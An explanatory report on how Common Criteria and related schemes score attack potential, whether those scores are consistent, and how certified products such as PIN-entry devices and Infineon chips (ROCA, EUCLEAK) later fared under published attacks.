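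A pass doesn't give the probability that someone will attack the product, or that an attack will succeed. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed a measure that would give at least the second probability. They modeled it on reliability engineering, which describes a machine by, for example, the probability that it runs for 1,000 hours without failing. They objected that security levels such as those of the Orange Book reflect the extent of a system's safeguards. A system with a higher level may well be more secure in use, but nobody can be sure of that or infer from the level how the system will behave.

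They replaced time with the attacker's effort, since a system that nobody attacks can go without a breach for ever. Effort would include money, time, experience and ability. It also covers cases where time makes little sense, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. If E is the effort spent before the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system survives an effort of e. The hazard rate is the chance of a breach per unit of further effort, given that there has been none so far.

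In the methodology's pass-number example, an attacker can try 60 of the 5,026 possible numbers an hour. If users pick their numbers at random, R(e) = 1 − 60e/5,026 after e hours, which falls in a straight line to zero after about 84 hours. The evaluator scores only one point on this line, the average time of 42 hours. But an attacker who gives up after one hour still has a 1.2% chance of success. If 100 attackers each spend an hour on a different account, the chance that at least one gets in is about 70%, yet the score is the same as for one attacker.

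For most systems, nobody knows the shape of R. In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ, so R(e) = exp(−λe) and past failures don't change the next attempt's chance of success. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons why the rate might fall or rise. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would lower it, but they also learn from their failures, which would raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel, but finding out would take experiments.

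A constant rate would also mean that, if attackers are similar and work independently, only their total effort matters, so a hundred attackers who each spend a day would be as dangerous as one who spends a hundred days. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attackers are independent, since they may share ideas or use the same few standard attacks.

### What the student attackers showed

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which two of these researchers joined a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Other people continued to use the target network, which had 22 Unix workstations and one shared file server. The researchers planted no weaknesses. They planned for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year students with a strong interest in computers. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical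 access to the workstations but not to the server. They reported what they did and why, while an experimenter monitored them and enforced the rules.

The pilot was meant to test whether such experiments were feasible, not to yield data for a model. The researchers didn't know how to include expertise in a measure of effort, so they chose attackers of similar skill. This made the results easier to interpret but left out much of what separates a Basic attacker from a High one.

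In a later experiment, described in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded what they did. From this and similar experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck. In the standard phase, attackers use established methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, attackers have run out of established methods and have to invent their own, and the chance of success drops again.

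In the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which a constant hazard rate produces. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, concluded that traditional reliability methods could apply. But in later data, a log-normal distribution fitted the times between detected intrusions significantly better.

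Even if the exponential result holds, it covers the standard phase, which matters least for the higher AVA_VAN levels. Students in that phase use known methods, many of which an evaluator should find in a public search. A High attacker is dangerous largely because he can go on to the innovative phase, where breaches are rare and so there is little data.

### Why certification kept its levels

Littlewood and colleagues identified most of the obstacles themselves. Reliability engineers can assume that a machine's conditions of use stay roughly the same, but attackers drop methods that fail and invent new ones, so past breaches are a poor guide to future ones. They also advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those have enough breaches to study, and admitted they were far from a theory that could assign numbers to particular systems.

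The amount of testing would also be a problem. Suppose the hazard rate λ is constant and a team of attackers makes no breach with a total effort of e. We can then be 95% confident that λ is at most about 3/e, by the same reasoning as for the target recogniser's 300 trials, and that the average effort to breach is at least about e/3. To show that a product takes an average of one year of expert work to break, a laboratory would need three years of work without a breach from experts who resemble the real attackers. Under the Common Criteria, an evaluator can reach a similar-sounding rating from a much shorter search and an estimate.

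Both approaches still need a single measure of effort that combines time, skill and resources. The first question Olovsson and colleagues hoped to answer with their experiment was how to derive one. The Common Criteria define the measure by convention, with the points table.

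## Are the scores reliable?

A scale based on convention can still be useful if harder attacks score higher and two laboratories give the same attack roughly the same score. Much of the evidence on both points comes from car security. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for car makers, uses the Common Criteria's five factors in one of its example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list a total of 0–13 as high feasibility, 14–19 as medium, 20–24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

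### Can evaluators add the points?

The standard ranks an expert above a proficient person but doesn't measure the difference in skill. The levels of each factor are only ranked, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 would describe the levels of expertise as well as the 0, 3, 6 and 8 that evaluators use. Adding scores across factors requires more than a ranking, because the sum treats 3 points for expertise as equal to 3 points for time.

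One possible defence is that the points are logarithms of cost. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, so the total would be the logarithm of some overall cost. In that case, doubling the time should always add the same number of points. The general method's time scale doesn't behave like this:

| Step on the time scale | Increase in time | Points added | Points per doubling |
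|---|---|---|---|
| One day to one week | 7 times | 1 | 0.4 |
| One week to two weeks | 2 times | 1 | 1 |
| Two weeks to one month | About 2 times | 2 | About 2 |
| One month to two months | 2 times | 3 | 3 |
| Two months to four months | 2 times | 6 | 6 |
| Three months to six months | 2 times | 7 | 7 |

The scale rises by 3 points a month from one month to four, so it is closer to linear than logarithmic.

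ENISA's smartcard table fits the idea better. In the identification phase, going from a day to a week (a sevenfold increase) adds 1 point, as does going from a week to a month (roughly fourfold). Going from standard to specialised equipment adds 2 points and raises the price limit 20-fold, or about 4.5-fold per point. So in the middle of these scales, a point represents roughly the same proportional increase in time as in money. This doesn't hold at the ends of the time scale, where a point can represent a 24-fold increase (an hour to a day) or a twofold one (one month to four, which adds 2 points).

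Even if the points were exact logarithms, adding them all together would be only partly justified. Labour cost is time multiplied by a rate of pay that depends on skill, so it makes sense to add the points for time and expertise, whereas equipment cost is added to labour cost. If an attack takes €20,000 of labour and €200,000 of equipment, doubling the labour raises the total cost by only 9%, but it raises the score by as much as it would for an attack that needed only labour.

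A more generous reading is that the points measure how rare capable attackers are. If one attacker in ten has the skill and one in ten has the equipment, then one in a hundred has both, as long as the two are independent. They usually aren't, because people with laboratory skills tend to work in laboratories. If everyone with the equipment also had the skill, one attacker in ten could carry out the attack, and adding the points would make capable attackers look ten times rarer than they are. The error would be largest for a well-funded organisation that has everything at once.

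*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, gives some evidence of how much the spacing of the points matters in practice. It compares the car standard's points with HEAVENS, an older car-security method that scores four factors from 0 to 3 and leaves out time. Across all 256 combinations of the four factors, the two methods gave the same feasibility rating in 189 cases (74%). HEAVENS gave a higher feasibility in 55 cases and a lower one in 12, and the two never differed by more than one level.

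This is fairly reassuring about the spacing but not about time. To make the comparison possible, Röttgermann and colleagues set the points for time to half the sum of the other four, so they left out any attack that takes unusually long or short for its difficulty, such as one where an expert with a laptop needs five months.

*PSP Framework* (2023) objects that the car standard's fixed weights keep users from adapting the model, which can produce misleading results. But Breier and Hou treat the values as examples that an organisation may replace, and the Common Criteria also let a national body replace the tables. Different weights would make the scale fit a technology better, but the sum would still have no meaning.

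Breier and Hou also describe a way to compare attack paths without adding up scores. One path dominates another if it is no harder on any of the five factors and causes at least as much damage. For example, if anyone can read a key through an open service port, a laboratory attack on the same key is irrelevant. Any sensible choice of numbers gives the same ranking.

Dominance leaves many pairs of attacks unranked. If one attack needs more skill and the other needs better equipment, neither dominates. With four factors of four levels each, and all combinations equally likely, dominance ranks only about 30% of pairs. It works better for comparing an attack with a stated attacker. If a claim lists the most time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attacker has, we can check whether an attack exceeds any of those five limits without adding up ratings. If it exceeds none, it is within the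 attacker's means.

### Would two laboratories agree?

Breier and Hou scored attacks on car components under different assumptions about the attacker. The table shows three of these attacks. A voltage glitch briefly disturbs the power supply to make a chip skip an instruction. An electromagnetic fault has a similar effect, using an electromagnetic pulse.

| Attack | First attacker, free access | Follower who owns the car or buys a spare part | Follower in a workshop | Follower who must act unnoticed |
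|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open service port | 4 (high) | 3 (high) | 7 (high) | 13 (high) |
| Voltage glitch to get past an access check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Electromagnetic fault during an update check | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 15 (medium) | 21 (low) |

The electromagnetic attack can receive any of the four ratings, although the component never changes. The first attacker needs up to six months, which scores 17, but once someone publishes the method, later attackers need a week, which scores 1. Two competent analysts could therefore differ by 16 points on time alone while agreeing on every technical fact. Access adds another 0 to 10 points.

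The Common Criteria settle some of this in advance. The security target describes the environment in which the product will be used, and under the smartcard rules, evaluators score the attacker who first develops an attack separately from one who repeats it. Breier and Hou propose similar rules for cars. The analyst should rate the attacker who repeats the attack, assume the widest access that any attacker able to cause the damage would have, and give a component no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it.

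Such rules can't determine how an evaluator interprets the categories. Breier and Hou say that Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), engineers at a car supplier, reported in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* that the method gave inconsistent results that often didn't match reality. The engineers singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. The same factor allowed three readings of the methodology's own pass-number example. Shaikh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, propose estimating the window of opportunity by simulation, because experts usually rate attacks on connected cars subjectively.

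In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026), experts at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, tried to predict Common Criteria attack potential from CVSS, a widely used score for the severity of software weaknesses. They used 20 weaknesses found by a single evaluator, because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. Their best straight-line fit put 12 of the 20 in the right band, 4 too low and 4 too high. They also called for a user guide to make evaluators' judgements more consistent.

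The agency's precaution suggests that evaluators disagree, but not by how much. Breier and Hou say they have not measured consistency between analysts and leave a study with independent teams to future work. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found little literature on expert subjectivity in that field and noted that existing methods attach no measure of confidence to their results.

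In the general method, a disagreement over whether an attack needs standard or specialised equipment changes its score by 4 points. The Enhanced-Basic band is only 4 points wide, so this always moves an attack out of that band. A disagreement over whether access is moderate or difficult changes the score by 6 points, which is enough to move an attack out of Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High.

The voltage glitch is a realistic case. Breier and Hou count the equipment as specialised, in line with the methodology's examples, so the first attacker scores 14, just enough for a product to pass at AVA_VAN.3. But they report that such equipment is available from tens of US dollars. An evaluator who classified it by price alone, as is normal under the smartcard rules, would call it standard, and the product would fail with a total of 10.

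If two evaluators agreed on each of the five factors 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five only 33% of the time. They would agree on the verdict more often, because some differences would cancel out or leave the band unchanged. To measure how often evaluators agree on the verdict, several laboratories would have to score the same written attacks separately.

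That study would test the scoring but not the search. Testing the search would require two laboratories to examine the same product independently. Suppose one found ten attacks and the other eight, with four in common. The first laboratory would have found half of the second's attacks, which suggests that it finds about half of all attacks and that about 20 exist. If both used the same standard techniques, they would tend to find the same attacks, and the true number would be higher than that. Even a rough estimate would supply the detection rate that the methodology leaves out.

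In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier report concerns that laboratories in different countries may not be consistent and that national interests may influence an assessment. They analysed 1,532 security targets but could not test this because certificates do not contain the necessary information.

### Can laboratories keep up with real attackers?

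Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, argued that the problem starts before anyone assigns points. He said that evaluators and real attackers are both motivated by fun and money, but that laboratories have limited resources and expertise that varies with the technology, while outside attackers are experts with unlimited resources. He concluded that the attackers are two steps ahead.

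His example is the buffer overflow, an attack that writes more data into memory than a program expects. Linux added defences, such as placing programs at random addresses, but attackers found ways around them, and each laboratory had to learn the new techniques. A laboratory that hasn't learned them will overestimate the skill or time the attack needs. The maker may then leave a weakness in place when an accurate score would have required a change to the product or its stated environment.

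The complaint about resources can be answered. No real attacker has unlimited resources, and the certificate covers only a limited one. An evaluator who has begun an attack can also judge that it would take six months without spending six months on it. But the laboratory can't make that judgment about an attack that never occurred to it.

The gap should therefore grow with the claimed level. In 2013, the methodology had no procedure for AVA_VAN.5, so CSEC, the Swedish certification body, told evaluators in *Scheme note 11* to follow the AVA_VAN.4 procedure while assuming a stronger attacker. The additional assurance had to come from the evaluator's own ability. Under the EU scheme, a national authority must now confirm the competence of a laboratory working at the "high" assurance level, including its ability to carry out tests at a specified attack potential (Andrukiewicz and Krawiec, 2025,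 *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*).

Ruiz Gualda thought that laboratories should do better when a product operates in a restricted environment. Limited access and secret design information hinder attackers there, while the laboratory gets the product and its documents from the developer. When anyone can buy and study a product, the laboratory competes with everyone who does.

### Smartcard rules on other products

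The smartcard rules have the most detailed definitions, so evaluators also use them on products they weren't designed for. GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices, has a group working on a better method for software. Its chair lists the difficulties in O'Donoghue (2026), *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. Smartcards often hold keys that many cards share, run simple software, and are hard to update, so the main danger is a physical attack that extracts a shared key.

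Many other devices differ on all of these points. A phone has a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of its processor that handles keys and other secrets. Each phone typically has its own key, so losing one key harms one phone. The worst case is a remote attack that works on millions of phones, and the number of samples the attacker destroys hardly matters for such an attack.

O'Donoghue gives the example of a published attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment that uses four weaknesses. The attacker starts with control of an Android process that is allowed to communicate with the environment. The first weakness, in a small program inside the secure area, lets the attacker write data to an address of his choice, and the second lets him redirect one of that program's commands. With the third, he runs his own code there. With the fourth, he replaces a table that the secure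 operating system uses and takes control of the whole environment.

Each weakness scores only 6 to 8 points in the identification phase, for one expert with one phone, standard equipment and up to a week or a month. (ENISA's 2025 table would give such an expert 8 points for a week and 9 for a month, so the scores are already slightly uncertain.) O'Donoghue's complaint is that the method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts. The result depends on how the evaluator combines them:

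- Adding the four scores gives 24 to 32 points before exploitation, enough for the phone to meet AVA_VAN.3 at the lower end and AVA_VAN.5 at the upper end.
- Scoring the chain as one attack of up to four months counts the expert and the equipment only once, for 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points. If a layman can then run a finished script within an hour on an ordinary computer, exploitation adds 2. The total is 13, and the phone fails every level.

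The second calculation follows the rule that a score covers the complete attack, but it gives hard software attacks low scores. Suppose that several experts spend two years finding the chain, using only public information and standard tools. Identification then scores 6 + 7 + 1 = 14, and the total with exploitation is 16, the lowest score at which the phone can meet even AVA_VAN.1. O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks on these environments are rare and that most weaknesses are not exploitable, so the low score understates how hard the work was.

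Whether the score is too low depends on what the buyer wants to know. The two years that the script's inventors spent developing it matter a great deal until the script is public, but after that anyone can use it to open the phone. The smartcard rules add the scores for developing an attack and for repeating it into one total. A buyer can't tell from that total how secure the phone is both before and after the script is released, but could from the separate scores.

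GlobalPlatform plans a catalogue of software attacks and a method for rating them. O'Donoghue's draft has three levels of resistance, for attacks ranging from basic code analysis with public tools to work that needs high expertise and significant time. It counts reverse engineering as part of the time an attack takes, so points for secret knowledge may be unnecessary. It also lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating that time.

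Andrukiewicz and Krawiec describe a Polish laboratory's evaluation of software for remote electronic signatures, which had to meet AVA_VAN.5. They found no commonly recognised catalogue of attacks on software, so they took the scoring values from a French scheme for certifying software products. One of their test attacks scored 29: 7 for time, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge, 1 for access and 2 for specialised software.

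The 11 points were for reading the source code. If the code leaked, or if an attacker could learn enough by taking the program apart, the score for the same attack could drop to 18. The laboratory calculated the score to show that its tests were demanding enough for AVA_VAN.5. The people involved have a reason to round up, because a high score makes a laboratory's tests look more thorough and helps the product pass if an attack succeeds.

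### A review of the standard's logic

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, asked whether the evidence that the standard demands would justify its conclusion. They rewrote the 2009 edition as an argument whose main claim is that the product's countermeasures sufficiently reduce the risk to what it protects, and set out the intermediate claims and the evidence for each. Graydon then looked for vague terms, hidden assumptions and missing evidence. He found 173 issues and dropped 52 because they came from the rewriting. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 poor explanations, and 33 mostly vague wording.

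One of Graydon and Kelly's published examples is about vulnerability analysis. The standard required a "focused" or "methodical" search and a product "resistant" to an attacker with Basic or High potential, but it didn't define any of these terms. They argued that without definitions, nobody can know how much confidence such a search deserves.

The criticism about missing definitions is weaker than it looks, because Graydon and a co-author deliberately left out the companion methodology, which contains the points table and describes how to search for vulnerabilities. They argued that a standard should be clear by itself. But evaluators use both documents, so the missing definitions would be a bigger problem for a buyer who reads only the standard than for a laboratory. Graydon was also not a security specialist, and the two declined to suggest better criteria for this part.

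Two of their other issues affect the search indirectly. The standard did not demand complete evidence that the delivered product came from the source code that the evaluators examined. If the product came from different code, the search at AVA_VAN.3 and above would concern a different program. The standard also required a design that protects itself from tampering, and treated this protection as all-or-nothing when it is a matter of degree. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, evaluators use the design description to guide their search.

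### Fixed tests or expert judgement

The United States dealt with inconsistency by leaving laboratories less to decide. Previously, a developer could choose its own EAL, and at EAL4 the laboratory's open-ended search extended to source code. From around 2010, the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), moved to protection profiles, each of which sets out the security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. The American profiles also specify tests for each requirement. NIAP came to accept only products that conform to an approved profile. These profiles typically require AVA_VAN.1, which is mainly a search of public sources.

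Profiles already existed, but developers had made little use of them. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that on average only 14% of certified products in a category conformed to a profile. They also found considerable differences in the security requirements of database products and operating systems that claimed conformance.

The 2014 version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which governments accept one another's certificates, lowered the general limit from EAL4 to EAL2, and so from AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.2. Members recognise higher components, up to those of EAL4, only if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of experts develops. A country can still certify a product against a High attacker, but the arrangement doesn't oblige other members to accept that part of the result.

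Gerald Krummeck, who headed the German laboratory of the evaluation company atsec, argued in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* that fixed tests cannot replace judgement, even though two laboratories can run them and compare the results. He wrote that an evaluation reduced to a checklist has "no value at all", because products of the same type still differ too much for any list to cover. He compared evaluators to doctors, who may start with a questionnaire but must be able to diagnose a disease that isn't on it. He also compared them to judges, who may reach different verdicts on the same case but have to give reasons that a higher court can examine.

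Readers' comments narrowed the disagreement. One reader argued that a laboratory can make its work repeatable by documenting its tests well enough for another laboratory to get the same results on the same product, and Krummeck agreed. Another reader defended NIAP's motives, saying that evaluations took so long and cost so much that some ended after the product had left the market. He added that the new approach did not compromise vulnerability analysis, the one area where he thought some subjectivity was acceptable.

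Krummeck has the stronger argument about the search for attacks. If every laboratory runs the same list of tests, they will all find and miss the same attacks, and an attacker can read the published list and try something else. Agreement between laboratories would then not show whether they had all missed an attack. Fixed rules are more useful in scoring, where price limits and sample counts replace words such as "specialised" and "difficult" without restricting what an evaluator may try.

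Krummeck's comparison with judges also depends on someone being able to read the evaluator's reasons, but these are in the technical report, which buyers normally don't receive.

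## How have certified products fared under later attack?

Buyers can't read the laboratory's reasons for passing a product, but they can see what happens when outsiders later attack it. One well-documented case involves payment terminals in British shops, and two others involve separate flaws in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon.

### PIN-entry devices

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely used devices for entering bank card PINs in British shops. British cards of the time couldn't encrypt the PIN, so it travelled from the device to the card in readable form. The card also sent the device a copy of the data on its magnetic strip. A thief who intercepted both could make a counterfeit card and withdraw cash in a country that had not adopted chips.

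Both models had passed Visa's evaluation. A device could pass if defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000. It could also pass if a PIN-stealing bug would be detected, take more than ten hours to insert, or cost over $25,000. The Ingenico model had also passed an evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association, against a Common Criteria protection profile. That profile required the device to detect a PIN tap with high probability or respond to it automatically.

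The researchers bought the devices online for under $20 each. Both models protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well but left the data line to the card exposed. The researchers could reach it with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other, and with some practice they could attach a tap in minutes. Their question-and-answer page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, estimates that the recording equipment costs a couple of hundred pounds and that the attack requires some experience of digital design. The researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

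They had sent a draft in November 2007 to the devices' makers, to Visa and APACS, and to GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran British certification. APACS replied that tampering was harder than the draft described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that the devices would stay in use. Visa (2008) wrote that it had learned nothing new about the devices' security from the paper. Ingenico didn't answer.

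GCHQ pointed out that the Ingenico device was "evaluated" but never "certified". A laboratory had examined it for APACS and written a secret report, but no certification body had supervised the work. The case is therefore stronger evidence about how a laboratory applied the method than about certificates. GCHQ had itself approved the protection profile, though, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that Chip & PIN machines are vulnerable to attack*.

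### ROCA: predictable RSA keys

RSA encryption and signatures use a private key that depends on two large secret prime numbers. The product of the primes is public, and RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from it. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that Infineon's library constructed its primes with far too little randomness, so an attacker could compute the private key from the public one without touching the chip. The attack belongs to an older class that uses partial knowledge of a secret key to guess the rest faster than by brute force (anarc.at, *ROCA*, 2017).

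Nemec (2017) estimated that breaking a vulnerable key on a single processor core would take, in the worst case, under three months for a 1,024-bit key and 100 years for a 2,048-bit key. The expected time is half that, and the work can be divided among many machines, so an attacker with 1,000 cores could expect to break a 2,048-bit key in about 18 days. The attacker can also recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds and skip sound ones. Nemec estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

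*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) identifies two German certificates from 2012 for chips with the flawed version of the library, and *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) lists the chips from both certificates among those that passed at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, and Infineon developed firmware updates, according to Dark Reading's *Factorization Bug Exposes Millions of Crypto Keys to ROCA Exploit*. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu also issued fixes or guidance. Estonia's identity cards used an affected chip. A memo had gone to all EU members in June, but it mentioned two other products and did not name Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues say the Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. Estonia blocked the affected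 cards on 3 November.

### EUCLEAK: listening to a chip sign

Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, attacked a different part of Infineon's library, which produces digital signatures with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and N is a public constant. The chip publishes r and s, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can compute the private key:

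d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The weakness was in the calculation of k⁻¹. Some steps took longer for some numbers than for others, and the chip's faint electromagnetic emissions revealed the differences. Infineon had tried to hide k by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was only 32 bits long, while k had up to 256, so Roche could work back to k.

Roche first studied a smartcard that had a similar chip and let him load keys of his own choice. He then attacked a YubiKey 5Ci, a token for logging in to websites, without knowing its key. The project took two years, with long pauses. Recording 200 signatures on the YubiKey took about five minutes, and Roche estimated that an attacker with a reliable way to open and reseal the token would need it for less than an hour. The analysis took about a day and was mostly done by hand. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for a better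 oscilloscope that he thought unnecessary.

Roche estimated that chips with this library went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024 (77 by the counts in his diagram, 83 by those in his annex). The same laboratory, TÜViT, did them all. The claimed level was AVA_VAN.4 for trusted platform modules, the chips that help secure a computer's start-up, and AVA_VAN.5 for the others. Roche extracted keys only from the smartcard and the YubiKey. He recorded similar signals on two newer chips but did not complete the attack.

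Roche contacted the companies and the German and French certification bodies on 19 April 2024. Within a week, Yubico confirmed that every YubiKey 5 was affected. It switched to its own library in May, but owners can't update older tokens. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips were vulnerable, but by 26 July it had a working patch with a mask as long as k. The vast majority of chips already in use can't be patched. On 3 July, while the disclosure was still confidential, a new German certificate for one chip family excluded all the cryptographic libraries from its scope.

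According to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*, Yubico's advisory stressed that an attacker needs the token itself, detailed knowledge of the account and specialised hardware. That is true, but AVA_VAN.5 is supposed to cover attackers with those resources.

### Scoring the three attacks

The papers give enough detail to score the attacks roughly with the tables above. The scores are based on three assumptions: finding ROCA took more than six months, EUCLEAK's two years count in full, and finding the PIN tap took the researchers up to a month. A follower is someone who repeats the attack after publication. Points are listed in the order time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

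| Attack | First attacker, general method | Follower, general method | Smartcard rules, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN tap | 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4 | Not applicable |
| ROCA, 2,048-bit key | 19 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 29 | 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11 | 14 + 12 = 26 |
| EUCLEAK | 19 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 30 | 1 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 12 | 14 + 12 = 26 |

The PIN tap is in the Basic band, so a device vulnerable to it would fail every AVA_VAN level. The attack takes minutes and costs a few hundred pounds, far below Visa's thresholds of ten hours and $25,000.

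Under the general method, both chip attacks score at least 25 points, the level at which a product can still pass at AVA_VAN.5, although repeating either attack scores only 11 or 12. The result depends almost entirely on how long the research took. If it had taken four months or less, ROCA would score at most 23 and EUCLEAK at most 24, and the chips would fail. Because Roche took long pauses during the EUCLEAK project, it could defensibly be counted as taking either more than four months or four months or less.

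The smartcard rules, which are meant for such chips, give a clearer answer. Both attacks score 26, enough for AVA_VAN.4 but below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Rating EUCLEAK as work for multiple experts in both phases would raise its score only to 30. Rating Roche's €10,000 set of instruments as standard equipment would instead lower the score to 22, and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.4 as well. These figures use the 2025 table, which is newer than the evaluations, so they show how the attacks rate now, not what the laboratory would have calculated in 2012.

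### The record across all certificates

A buyer can't judge how often certified products fail from three cases that researchers chose because they were striking. Janovsky and colleagues, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria's website and looked for the same products in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of flaws. Their program accepted a match if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

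The program linked 362 certificates, or 6.8%, to at least one published flaw. That share is probably too low, because the program matched only 684 certificates to any database entry. Of those 684, 53% had a flaw, which is probably too high a share because a product is more likely to have an entry if someone has reported a flaw in it.

About 59% of the flaws became public after the product's certification. The other 41% were already public, and an evaluator's search of public sources should have found them. Some certified versions may have included a patch, but the public documents don't include that information. One vendor, though, took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before it.

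The researchers also tested whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if one ranking exactly reverses the other and 0 if one shows no overall tendency to rise or fall with the other.

| Assurance measure | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
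| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Configuration management capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with a higher AVA_VAN level had almost as many published flaws as others, but the flaws were less severe on average. This difference is hard to attribute to the search for attacks that AVA_VAN requires. Configuration management, or how a developer tracks versions and parts, correlates just as strongly with lower severity, and the two requirements rise together because developers usually claim them in packages. Products with high levels may also be of different types, or be harder for outsiders to obtain and study.

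The figures are even weaker evidence about AVA_VAN.5, because the analysis excludes smartcards. Smartcard makers seldom use the public database. It contained only two flaws that matched certified cards: ROCA, which matched 16 certificates, and a flaw in the chip of Google's Titan login token, which matched 7. EUCLEAK came later. A search for references between certificates found 119 more that cited the 16 ROCA ones, so counting only direct matches can miss most of the products that may share a flaw.

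### Why the evaluations missed these attacks

Drimer and colleagues list several ways an evaluated product can fail. The standard may be defective, the protection profile may leave out a protection the product needs, or the evaluator may miss an attack or overestimate the effort it takes. The cases above mostly involve a wrong scope, a missed attack, or overestimated effort, though the evidence doesn't always show which.

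Some evaluations had the wrong scope. The PIN-entry profile assumed that a cheap device could protect its link to the card, which Drimer and colleagues doubted. Whether the link mattered depended on choices that banks made elsewhere, such as buying cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN. An engineer could therefore meet every requirement for his own part without learning that the link was the weak point. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certificate assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. They also discuss a certified smartcard that leaked its signature key through timing. Its cryptographic library, which had its own certificate, offered both protected functions and faster unprotected ones, and the card's developer had probably used the unprotected ones by mistake.

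EUCLEAK seems to be an attack nobody looked for, since Roche describes a flaw that went unnoticed for 14 years and through 80 evaluations. If each evaluation had been an independent search with a 4% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be under 4%. But one laboratory did them all, on versions of the same library, so they may amount to little more than one search. ROCA is probably also an attack nobody looked for. If the evaluators treated the method for choosing primes as part of the cryptographic algorithm, which is outside their remit, they may have had no reason to examine it.

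Some certified products may have been vulnerable because someone overestimated the effort an attack would take. If Visa already knew about the PIN tap, as its letter implies, someone had presumably judged the attack harder than it was or accepted the risk. APACS openly disputed the difficulty. The chip cases may also involve overestimated effort if the laboratory noticed the uneven timing and judged it harmless, but outsiders can't tell because its detailed results are confidential.

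Drimer and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. A manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so it will prefer an easy one. They proposed that certification bodies pay outsiders for each vulnerability found in a certified product that the public has to rely on, so that careless evaluations would cost the regulator money. The reward would be $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. GCHQ replied that certification bodies already counter this tendency by supervising each evaluation, which hadn't happened with the PIN-entry devices. Certification bodies did supervise the evaluation of Infineon's chips, so poor supervision can't be the whole explanation.

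### The case for the certificates

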